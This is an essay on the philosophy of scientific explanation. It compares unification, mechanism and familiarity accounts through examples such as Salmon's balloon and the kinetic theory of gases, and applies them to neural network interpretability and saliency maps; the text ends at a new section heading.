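# What Makes an Explanation of a Neural Network Adequate: Unification, Mechanism or Familiarity

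## Three standards of explanation, and what there is to explain in a neural network

Unlike a description, a scientific explanation shows why something happens. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what makes an explanation good. On the unification standard, an explanation is good to the extent that it derives many phenomena from few principles. On the mechanism standard, it is good to the extent that it shows the real parts, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon, and on the familiarity standard, to the extent that it relates the phenomenon to what its audience already finds natural. The dispute now extends to neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, because engineers can read every number inside a network but usually cannot say how it does its task.

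The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, uses a story to compare unification and mechanism. A friend of his, sitting in a jet before take-off, asked a boy with a helium balloon which way it would move when the plane accelerated. The boy thought it would move towards the back. The friend said it would move forwards, which other passengers and a flight attendant doubted. When the plane accelerated, the balloon moved forwards.

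One explanation is by mechanism, and it traces the forces that the air exerts. As the plane speeds up, its rear wall pushes on the air beside it, so the pressure at the back of the cabin rises slightly above the pressure at the front. This difference pushes any volume V of cabin air forward with a force of ρVa (density times volume times acceleration), which is just enough for that air to keep up with the plane. The balloon gets the same push as the air it displaces but weighs less, so it accelerates faster than the plane and drifts towards the front.

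The other explanation uses Einstein's principle of equivalence instead of air pressure. Under this principle, acceleration is physically equivalent to a gravitational field, so a plane accelerating forwards is like one with extra gravity pulling towards its tail. Helium balloons rise against gravity, so this one moves forwards. The same principle explains the extra weight a passenger feels when a lift starts upwards, and many other phenomena, which is why Salmon counts the explanation as unification.

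A third explanation, which is not in Salmon, would meet the familiarity standard. If a nearly full bottle of water is lying on its side in a car when the car pulls away, the water moves to the back of the bottle and the bubble moves to the front. The balloon moves forward through the cabin air in the same way. Many people will find this the most satisfying of the three explanations, though it gives anyone who doubts that air behaves like water no further reason to believe it. Familiarity also misled the people in the cabin, since everyone is used to seeing loose things slide backwards in an accelerating vehicle.

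Salmon thought neither of the two physical explanations was intrinsically better. Which one to give depends on the circumstances, and the principle of equivalence would have been far too sophisticated for the boy. But Salmon also insisted that psychological satisfaction is not the criterion of success. He suggested treating unification and mechanism as separate virtues, so that a theory might score high on one and low on the other.

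### What a network computes

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Its inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Layers of units sit between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. In a network that sorts things into classes, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit.

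A network small enough to remember in full can take one number x and classify it as "far" from zero or "near" to it. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so their weights are 1 and −1. The logit for "far" is the sum of the two activations, and the logit for "near" is always 2. If x is −3, the activations are 0 and 3, the logits are 3 and 2, and the output is "far". If x is 1, the logits are 1 and 2, so the output is "near". Ten numbers, counting the biases, determine the network's output for every input.

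Because of the kink in ReLU, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, as Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI*. Without the kink, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, in which each input makes its own contribution regardless of the rest.

Engineers do not choose the weights of a real network by hand. They start from random weights, run the network on examples, and compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

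new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Gradient descent repeats this a very large number of times. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that it can set the values of millions or even billions of weights and biases. Nobody plans what these values should do together. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown". Training may also produce different weights from the tidy ones above. For example, first-layer weights of 2 and −0.5, with 0.5 and 2 in the next layer, give exactly the same outputs.

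Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever someone offers to explain it the explanans. Even the ten-number network has four explananda. The first is a single output, such as the answer "far" for −3. The second is a regular behaviour, such as always giving 3 and −3 the same answer. The third is the internal computation, or what each unit does to produce the answer. The fourth is the outcome of training, or why gradient descent arrived at these weights and not at others that would have worked equally well.

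Writers on AI tend to distinguish fewer explananda. Páez separates single predictions from the model as a whole, and *Explainability Through Systematicity* separates demands to explain a model's inner workings from demands to explain how a given output came about and why anyone should accept it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that interpretability researchers chiefly want to explain generalisation, meaning how a network handles inputs that were not in its training data. That question involves all of the last three explananda.

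### Deduction without explanation

The modern debate began with Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. On their view, to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury dips before it climbs. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that someone has put it in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury considerably more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the tube widens first, so the column drops, then rises once the heat reaches the mercury.

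Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement of what is to be explained (the explanandum) must follow logically from the statements that explain it (the explanans). The explanans must contain laws that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. On this account, prediction has the same form as explanation and differs only in timing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the underlying idea is that an explanation brings understanding by showing that the event was to be expected.

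Two simple counterexamples undermined the model, and Salmon retells both in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1990). If it is a law that a storm follows whenever the barometer drops sharply, we can deduce the storm from the drop. But the drop does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. The other example, due to Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole of height h with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length s = h / tan θ, and this seems a perfectly good explanation of the shadow. But we can equally deduce the pole's height from its shadow, using h = s × tan θ, and hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the height.

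So a sound deduction from true laws is not enough to explain something. Salmon's reason is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round, and this focus on causes leads towards accounts of mechanism. The deductive-nomological model also left open how laws themselves are explained, as Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote. Michael Friedman later tried to answer that question with his theory of unification.

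### Why the weights are not already the explanation

Anyone with a computer and a trained network's weights can deduce the network's exact output for any input. The premises are true and testable, and they predict outputs that nobody has yet seen. The deduction also escapes both counterexamples. A barometer reading only accompanies a storm, but weights and activations produce the output, and they do so in the same order as the deduction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. They also borrow David Marr's distinction between what a machine computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical form that carries out the algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about networks at the physical level and rather little at the two levels above it. But if an exact deduction is already available, the claim that anything is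 missing needs an argument.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that we can already explain neural networks. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its makers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it matched expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories. Erasmus et al. propose explaining why it put an image in a particular class by listing the pixel values, every weight and connection, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, from which the classification follows.

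They argue that a complex explanation is still an explanation. If we replace one law in a sound explanation with a hundred laws that jointly imply it, the deduction still goes through. They make the same argument for causal and mechanistic accounts, since a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, but understanding varies from person to person, and an engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist cannot. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to cover fewer cases. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, then for positive inputs it is enough to know that the output equals the input.

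An obvious objection is that an explanation nobody can follow explains nothing to anybody. Another is that reciting a billion multiplications merely runs the network again by hand. Erasmus and colleagues can answer the first by pointing out that people often have explanations they do not yet understand, and that having one is part of how they come to understand it. The second is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone's psychology.

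The small network's ten numbers yield "far" for the input −3, which is a fair explanation of that single output, but they include a weight that made no difference. The unit for positive inputs is inactive at −3, so its weight could have been 50 without changing the output. In a similar example from Salmon, someone casts a spell on a sample of salt and drops it in water. All hexed salt dissolves, so it validly follows that the sample dissolves, even though the spell is irrelevant.

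The list explains the network's regular behaviour less well. Running the network on one input after another will never establish that x and −x always get the same answer. For that, somebody has to notice that the two first-layer weights mirror each other and that the next layer treats the two units alike. No entry on the list records this pattern in the ten numbers. The list also cannot explain why training produced these weights, because in that case the weights are what needs explaining. The argument of Erasmus and colleagues is strongest for single outputs, which is also the case they chose.

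Páez objects even to that case, because Hempel required laws to be general and a list of weights is a long conjunction of particular facts about one object. This is right under a strict reading of the deductive-nomological model. It is less damaging than it looks, because the function those weights define also determines the output for inputs nobody has tried, which a summary of past data does not. Páez concedes elsewhere in the same chapter that a trained model is more like a law than a single event. Páez also objects that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would give equally accurate predictions. That objection fails wherever someone has the file containing the weights, even though the data may not single out one set.

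A better objection comes from Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, who points out that Erasmus and colleagues left unification off their list of accounts. Complexity does matter under that standard, because an explanation is better when it draws more kinds of conclusion from fewer kinds of premise. The mammogram network needs an enormous number of premises to reach conclusions about one narrow subject. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation, and that unification is a standard for whole theories, not single arguments. They add that the theory of neural networks already has some unity, since gradient descent and the 18-layer design are used for many tasks. This is true, but the explanation of the mammogram network still has to list just as many weights.

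Much of this is a quarrel over who gets to keep the word "explanation". If Erasmus and colleagues keep it, the question returns as which explanation is better, and by what measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose formulas for such virtues. They measure how well an explanation E ties observations together by how much more probable it makes them jointly than one at a time:

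log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

In the small network, given the inputs, the ten weights make every output certain, so the formula's ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The sentence "the output is 'far' when x is more than 2 away from zero" also makes every output certain, so it scores 0 too. Another of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measures, conciseness, does distinguish the two explanations, because it measures an explanation's length in bits. The difference in length is slight for ten weights but would be vast for a billion, if anyone could find a sentence that described the larger network's outputs.

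Finding an explanation may be hard for reasons that have little to do with human patience. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer certain formal questions about them. Under standard assumptions, the questions are strictly harder for ordinary layered networks than for a family of decision diagrams that includes decision trees. The difficulty of interpreting a network therefore depends partly on the network itself, and Erasmus and colleagues attribute too much of it to the audience.

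The unification standard requires an explanation to derive many of a network's behaviours, and preferably those of other networks too, from far fewer principles than the network has weights. The mechanism standard requires an explanation to identify real parts of the network and show how their organised activity produces the output, so that altering a part changes the output as the explanation predicts. The familiarity standard requires an explanation to put the computation in terms its audience already finds natural, as "distance from zero" does for the ten numbers.

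## Gases as billiard balls: explanation by what is familiar

The standard example of explaining something by the familiar is the kinetic theory of gases. In this theory, a gas is a huge number of molecules in constant random motion, and its pressure, as the textbook publisher OpenStax explains, comes from their collisions with the container walls. Teachers often ask students to picture the molecules as tiny billiard balls. Most people have seen a ball bounce off a cushion, and to picture gas pressure they need to imagine little more than that happening an enormous number of times a second.

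The picture also supports a calculation. Suppose a single ball of mass m flies straight back and forth at speed v between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. Each time it bounces off the right-hand wall, its momentum changes from mv to −mv, so the wall takes up 2mv. The ball comes back after a round trip of 2L, which lasts 2L/v. The average force on the wall is therefore

2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L

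Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mv²/V, where V is the volume of the box. If the speed stays the same and the volume halves, the pressure doubles, as Robert Boyle found for real gases at constant temperature. A real gas has many molecules moving in all directions, so the full calculation includes a sum over the molecules and a factor of one third, but the reasoning is the same.

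This calculation uses Newton's laws of motion and the assumption that the balls lose no speed when they bounce, so it doesn't depend on anyone having seen a billiard ball. Real billiard balls do lose speed. If you shake a box of them and put it down, they soon lie still on the bottom. Someone who reasoned purely from experience with billiard balls would expect the air in a room to settle in a thin layer on the floor. The analogy works only because physicists have already decided which properties of billiard balls to ignore, including this loss of speed.

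Fluids are at least as familiar as billiard balls, but the idea that heat is a fluid, called caloric, also turned out to be wrong. It fitted the view of most 18th-century scientists that the particles of a gas repel each other. The theory correctly predicted that heating a gas raises its pressure, because the gas gains more of this self-repelling fluid, and that squeezing a gas makes it hotter, because the same amount of caloric is concentrated in a smaller space.

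### Where curiosity rests

The physicist Percy Bridgman, quoted in Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), thought the essence of explanation was reducing a situation to elements "so familiar that we accept them as a matter of course", at which point our curiosity rests.

The philosopher William Dray extended the idea to theories about things that nobody can see. In his view, geometrical optics explains the length of a shadow because a ray diagram lets us think of light as something that travels, so that some of it passes over the wall and the rest stops at the surface. Similarly, we can think of a gas as a crowd packed into a tent. Dray argues that if the jostling of the crowd would not explain why the tent's walls strain and collapse, the kinetic theory would not explain how gases behave.

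Dray is probably right that the explanations of the tent and the gas are either both adequate or both inadequate, but familiarity need not be the reason. People shoving against canvas and molecules hitting steel both transfer momentum to a wall, and they follow the same laws of motion. If nobody had ever seen a crowd in a tent, molecules would still press on their containers, and the explanation of gas pressure would be just as good.

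Friedman calls the familiarity view "surprisingly popular" and thinks it plainly inadequate. Physics often explains familiar things by strange ones. Most people have seen light reflect in a mirror and refract in a glass of water, but physicists explain this by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves, which hardly anyone finds natural. If explanations had to rely on what is familiar, most of contemporary physics would explain nothing. Being used to something is also different from understanding it, since we are all used to radios, televisions and refrigerators, but few of us know why they behave as they do.

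A defender of Bridgman could reply that physicists get used to electromagnetic waves. Wolfgang Pauli, quoted in *Understanding Physics* (2021), similarly defended quantum mechanics by saying that once physicists have settled on the new concepts, those concepts will come to seem visualisable too. This may well be true, but electromagnetic theory already explained refraction when the waves were still new and strange. Physicists became comfortable with the theory partly because it explained so much, so their comfort cannot be what made it explanatory.

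The refrigerator example is harder to answer because it shows that people can stop asking questions too early. Suppose someone asks how a heat pump warms a house in winter and learns that it is a refrigerator that cools the garden. The answer is true, and refrigerators are familiar to most people. Many would stop asking there, without any idea of how either machine moves heat from a cold place to a warm one. They have made progress by turning two puzzles into one, but this is the kind of progress that Friedman's own theory of unification values.

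The familiarity standard is about people's minds, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss it. Hempel thought that words such as "understanding" had no place in the logic of explanation, since what makes sense to one person may not to another. Friedman disagrees. Rational belief is also a matter of psychology, but if the evidence makes a belief rational, it presumably does so for anyone who has that evidence. Understanding could be objective in the same way, and a theory of explanation ought to account for it.

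### What is already understood, and what needs no explaining

The philosopher Michael Scriven rejected the familiarity account but held a view close to it. He thought that each person has a "realm of understanding", the phenomena that the person already understands in a given context, and that an explanation connects something outside the realm to something inside it. The refrigerator is not a problem for this view, because it stays outside most people's realm however often they use one. Strange physics is not a serious problem either, because a physicist's realm can include electromagnetic waves.

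Friedman therefore needs a different argument against Scriven, and finds one in fundamental physics. Physicists can explain other things by the behaviour of the most basic particles, even though that behaviour is a brute fact and they do not understand why it occurs.

Whether this works depends on what "understood" means. Friedman takes it to mean knowing why the thing happens. If every explanans had to be understood in this way, each explanation would need another before it, and no explanation could begin. But Scriven's view is still tenable if understanding something only requires knowing how it behaves and being able to reason with it. Physicists understand the repulsion between two electrons in this weaker sense, even if they have no deeper account of it.

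Stephen Toulmin's "ideals of natural order" are the behaviours that scientists of a given period treat as needing no explanation. Aristotle thought a moving cart needed something to keep it moving, whereas Newton held that a body left to itself keeps moving in a straight line for ever, and that only a change in its motion needs a cause. On his view, Toulmin explains something by showing how an apparent departure from the ideal fits it after all. The ideal need not be familiar, since nobody has ever watched a body coast for ever, so neither strange physics nor the refrigerator counts against Toulmin.

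Ideals of this kind are a problem because they change. Friedman calls this the "intellectual fashion" view, but admits that the name is uncharitable, because its supporters believe there can be good reasons for choosing one ideal over another, usually to do with predictive power. N. R. Hanson, for example, described theories as starting out as "black boxes", mere devices for calculation, becoming "grey boxes" as their predictions succeed, and ending up as "glass boxes" that set the standard for what counts as intelligible. Friedman grants that history offers a lot of support for this, but he would prefer a single sense of understanding in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provided it. That is more of a hope than a refutation, and its value depends on whether somebody can supply such a sense.

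### Seeing what follows without calculating

The best modern defence of this family of views comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. They allow standards to vary between scientists and periods, as Toulmin did, but they look at what people can do with a theory, however natural or unnatural it feels. *Understanding Physics* sets out the two criteria at the centre of their account, in the form that de Regt gave them in 2017:

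- Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can tell, in rough qualitative terms, what typically follows from it, and need no exact calculation to do so.

De Regt and Dieks illustrate this with a gas. Molecules fly about in a container and push on its walls when they hit them. If we heat the gas, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure goes up. If we shrink the container instead, the molecules reach the walls more often, and the pressure also goes up. We can see this without working out mv²/L. This kind of reasoning comes before the exact calculation and helps scientists decide which calculation to do.

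Bridgman's followers admired this same picture, but the reason for valuing it is now that people can use it to work out what a gas will do. Being used to billiard balls is only one of the things that might help them. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's 2017 book of that name, lists familiarity among the qualities that can make a theory usable, along with simplicity, scope, causation, unification, mechanism and visualisability. Which of these qualities matter depends on the scientists' skills.

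The refrigerator now causes no difficulty. If someone leaves one open in a closed kitchen, a person who knows it only as an appliance may well expect the room to cool. Another person, who knows that it takes heat from the inside and releases it at the back, and that the motor adds more, can see that the room will get warmer. Both are equally familiar with refrigerators, but only the second has an intelligible theory of how they work.

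Strange physics can also meet this criterion, which de Regt traces to a definition of understanding in Werner Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty relations (Brain Inspired, *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, 2025). In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger thought that Heisenberg's abstract, matrix-based quantum theory could not be intelligible because nobody could picture an atom with it. De Regt disagrees. He thinks a theory is intelligible if physicists can see roughly where it leads. Pictures are useful, but *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) also stresses that a theory can be intelligible without them.

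The account has a much weaker requirement for truth. Lord Kelvin thought that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether we could make a mechanical model of it. Physicists later abandoned that test, but de Regt argues in *Kelvin's dictum revived* that such models can still provide understanding even if they do not depict anything real. He follows Ludwig Boltzmann, who by 1899 no longer thought mechanical models were realistic but kept using them to make sense of phenomena.

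For gases, that is a substantial concession. Salmon recounts that some 19th-century scientists found the kinetic theory useful but still regarded molecules as fictions. In the first decade of the 20th century, Jean Perrin made tiny spheres of gamboge, a yellow resin, less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, and explained their jittery motion by collisions with even smaller particles. This work was crucial to his case that molecules are real. It did not make the kinetic theory any easier to use, so by de Regt's criterion it did not make the theory more intelligible, even though it was important evidence on whether the explanation was right.

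Caloric theory also meets the intelligibility criterion, since anyone who pictures heat as a fluid can see that a heated gas should push harder. The separate requirement to fit the evidence rules it out. That seems the right result, but it means that the evidence separates good explanations from bad ones, and intelligibility is considered only afterwards.

Critics think the two requirements are too permissive, even together. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of just-so stories, which can be easy to follow, consistent and compatible with the facts without providing much understanding. De Regt also accepts that in some contexts a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it, which many philosophers would see as a reason to reject the account.

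*Understanding Physics* develops this point using de Regt's own comparison between a theory and an oracle. De Regt argues that an oracle that always predicted correctly would not satisfy scientists, because they want to know how the predictions come about. But textbook quantum mechanics meets his criterion while leaving open what quantum systems are made of. Physicists with a perfect feeling for its consequences might still not know what is going on. *Understanding Physics* concedes that quantum mechanics is better than an oracle, since it at least shows the steps that lead to a prediction, but holds that deeper understanding needs a mechanism. Someone who accepts this can still use de Regt's criterion to test whether people have grasped an explanation, and use a different criterion to test the explanation itself.

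### The feeling of understanding

De Regt's criterion is safer than relying on the feeling that an explanation makes sense. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling is a poor sign that an explanation is correct, partly because two biases contribute to it. People are overconfident about what they know, and once they learn how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it. Since explanations usually come after the event, many will feel right whether or not they are. For Trout, a good explanation is an accurate one, regardless of whether it produces this feeling.

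De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, read Trout as dismissing understanding altogether, and defended a practical kind of understanding that helps scientists gain knowledge. Trout replied that de Regt had missed his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. They hold similar views about the feeling of understanding, as neither thinks that understanding consists of a feeling.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known evidence on this question, also in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their design. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items. Next, they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism,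 read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the items higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, which suggests that it was not just being tested that made people more modest. Other researchers have since reported the illusion in children and adult experts.

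One reason may be that "How does this work?" has two meanings. Someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people judging their own understanding may answer the easier question, and so mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, illustrates the effect with a refrigerator, which is also Friedman's example, saying that most people would claim to understand how it works, but most would stammer if asked to explain it step by step.

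*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that the same illusion affects scientific thinking, though it does not claim that anyone has measured it there. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, because people may mistake what they can easily look up for what they already know. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is more hopeful and recommends formal models and preregistration (publicly committing to a prediction or analysis before seeing the data). Each makes it harder for researchers to decide afterward that they had understood all along.

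These findings count more against Bridgman's test than de Regt's. Bridgman's test is whether curiosity has come to rest, and the participants had presumably not been curious about zippers for years, so they would have passed. De Regt's test requires people to show that they can do something, and a demand of that sort exposed the illusion. De Regt told Brain Inspired that he and his colleagues are now trying to build a common benchmark of understanding for people and machines, partly from questions about what would happen if things were different. But he hesitates to say that a machine that passed would really understand.

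### Pictures of what a network looked at

Researchers who study neural networks ran into the same problem with saliency maps. These are pictures that colour each pixel of an image according to how much it is supposed to have mattered to the network's answer. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman proposed a simple way to make one for a deep image network. Take the logit for a class, such as "bird", and work out how fast it changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter:

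saliency of a pixel = |slope of the logit with respect to that pixel|

The resulting maps tend to look speckled, and other researchers soon found ways to make them cleaner. One was guided backpropagation, which Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014. It works backwards through the network as if finding the slopes, but also sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. It often produces a crisp outline of the bird, with the beak and eye picked out. This is a natural explanation because it shows roughly what a person would point to when asked how they knew it was a bird.

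In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depended on what the network had learned. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys the network's ability to recognise objects, so a map that shows why the trained network classified a photograph as a bird should look quite different afterwards. The researchers compared the maps before and after by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

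The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed while the layers near the output were random. The same was true of a method that combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights broad regions of an image. The maps from plain slopes and from Grad-CAM alone did change, so those methods passed. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Two methods that multiply slopes by the pixel values still traced the shape of a handwritten digit, even though the shape was now unrelated to the label. The researchers also found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a fixed procedure that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training, so people had been mistaking outlines of the objects in the photographs for the network's reasons.

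In 2020, Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf explained mathematically why several related methods go wrong. These methods pass importance backwards by multiplying one matrix per layer. If the rules discard negative contributions, the product of many of these matrices converges towards a single fixed pattern. The later layers, which determine the predicted class, can then change the pattern's brightness but barely alter its shape.

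Other researchers have criticised the randomisation test. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results might be due to the tasks. If the object is the only thing in the image worth responding to, maps from a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it for legitimate reasons. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that randomising from the output end leaves much of the activity in earlier layers intact, so even a sound method should give partly similar maps. They also found that this test can rank methods differently from a test of how well they identify the pixels that affect the output. A map that fails the randomisation test is still suspect, but one cannot simply treat the amount of change as a score.

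A map that changes with the weights, and so passes the test, can still mislead. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that a popular class of methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network would respond to a changed input. Methods in this class give each input feature a score, and the scores add up exactly to the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline input. The class includes integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

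The ten-number network shows how this can go wrong. Its logit for "far" is 3 when the input is −3 and 0 when the input is 0. With 0 as the baseline, the single input gets all the credit, a score of +3. Raising the input from −3 to −2 lowers the logit to 2, even though readers would naturally take the positive score to mean that a higher input makes the answer "far" more likely.

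## Many gas laws from one theory: explanation by unification

The kinetic theory of gases is Friedman's main example too, but he thinks it explains gases well because so much follows from it. If physicists could derive only the Boyle–Charles law (pressure times volume is proportional to temperature) from the mechanics of molecules, Friedman argues, they would have exchanged one brute fact for another and would understand gases no better than before. But because the same mechanics also yields Graham's law (light gases diffuse faster than heavy ones) and the specific heats of gases (the energy it takes to warm them by a degree), physicists now have to accept only one fact instead of three unrelated ones.

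A little algebra shows how this works. For N molecules of mass m, the calculation for a single ball in a box becomes

PV = ⅓ N m⟨v²⟩

where P is the pressure, V the volume and ⟨v²⟩ the average squared speed. Physicists then add one assumption, that the average kinetic energy of a molecule is proportional to the temperature T:

½ m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2) kT

Here k is a constant. Substituting the second equation into the first gives PV = NkT, the Boyle–Charles law. The second equation also makes the typical speed at a given temperature proportional to 1/√m. Hydrogen molecules have a sixteenth of the mass of oxygen molecules, so they move and diffuse about four times as fast. Warming a sealed container of helium by one degree takes (3/2)Nk of energy, because all the energy goes into the motion of the molecules.

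The laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. Friedman concludes that the essence of scientific explanation is reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as given. He credits the philosopher William Kneale with suggesting much the same in 1949.

Friedman sets three tests for a theory of explanation. It should be general, covering most of the scientific theories we regard as explanatory. It should be objective, so that what counts as an explanation does not change with the tastes of scientists or periods. And it should specify what kind of understanding explanations provide, and how. By these tests, the familiarity standard fails on generality and Toulmin's ideals of natural order fail on objectivity. The deductive-nomological model does well on objectivity but does little to account for understanding, since we can have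 good reason to expect a storm without understanding it.

Friedman thinks earlier philosophers went wrong by looking at explanations one at a time. If we consider only the fact being explained, the facts that explain it and the link between them, we are bound to look for something special about the explaining facts, such as being familiar or natural. On his view, a good explanation gives us understanding by simplifying our whole picture of the world, and the facts it starts from can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics. This also lets him answer the old complaint that science only replaces one puzzle with another. The complaint would be fair if mechanics explained only the Boyle–Charles law, but it explains other gas laws too.

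### Counting laws

To make this idea precise, Friedman needs a way to count laws. Let K be the set of laws that scientists accept, together with every law that follows from them. K is infinite, so no theory can make it smaller. Counting the laws in a textbook does not work either, because anyone can join the Boyle–Charles law (B) and Graham's law (G) with "and" and call the result one law. Any law can also be split in two, so we cannot count "B and G" as two laws just because it has two parts. If P follows from a law S, then S is equivalent to P together with "if P then S".

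Friedman's solution is to consider what evidence we could have for each part. Our only reason to believe "if P then S" may be that we already believe S, whereas we can measure the pressure of a gas without learning anything about diffusion. He builds up his definition like this:

- One law is *acceptable independently* of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting it that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other.
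- A *partition* of a law is a set of laws that are jointly equivalent to it, each of which is acceptable independently of it.
- A law is *K-atomic* if it has no partition.
- The *K-cardinality* of a set of laws is the smallest number of K-atomic laws that are jointly equivalent to the set.
- A law *reduces* a set if adding it to the set lowers the set's K-cardinality.
- A law S *explains* another law if the other law is one of S's independently acceptable consequences, and S reduces the set of those consequences.

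Let M be the laws of mechanics as they apply to molecules, and H the law for specific heats. The independently acceptable consequences of M include B, G and H. If these are the only ones and each is K-atomic, the set has a K-cardinality of 3. If we add M to the set, the whole set is equivalent to M alone, because the other three laws follow from M. If M is also K-atomic, the K-cardinality falls to 1, so M explains B, G and H.

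The consequences of "B and G" are B and G, which together have a K-cardinality of 2. Adding the conjunction leaves that number at 2, because the conjunction can be partitioned into B and G and so does not count as a single law. It therefore explains neither of them. This is the right result, and Hempel and Oppenheim could not get it, because B does follow from "B and G".

Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, point out that the reduction in the number of assumptions could disappear if each derivation needed its own extra principle to connect molecules with gases. For gases, a single assumption about temperature and kinetic energy is enough for all three derivations.

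The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised a more serious objection in 1976. On Friedman's definition, only K-atomic laws can explain anything. But the Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics (energy is conserved) together explain how a gas behaves when it expands without gaining or losing heat. Physicists have separate evidence for these two laws, so their conjunction is not K-atomic and should explain nothing. M may not be K-atomic either, since mechanics consists of several laws of motion and there may be separate evidence for each.

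Roche and Sober accept that this refutes the definition but think a small change to the definition would answer the objection. They require every non-logical term in the explanans to matter to the derivation. B follows from "B and G" whatever we put in place of G, so the conjunction still fails to explain B. The law for an expanding gas, however, depends on both laws that Kitcher mentions, so together they can explain it.

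Their own objection is harder to answer. Imagine two groups of physicists who accept the same laws. One group measured pressures and diffusion rates before anybody thought of molecules. The other has evidence only for M and worked out B and G from it. For the second group, B is not acceptable independently of M, so by Friedman's definition M explains B for the first group but not for the second. But whether molecules explain gas pressure should not depend on who did which experiment, and Friedman's own test of objectivity seems to rule out such dependence.

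Friedman could reply that the evidence people could have is what matters, not the evidence they do have. But people could have separate evidence that light bodies obey mechanics and that heavy bodies do. M would then have a partition, so it would explain nothing, and Roche and Sober show that the same would happen to every other law. Friedman's way of counting therefore fails, though the gas example that motivated it remains persuasive.

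### Counting patterns of argument

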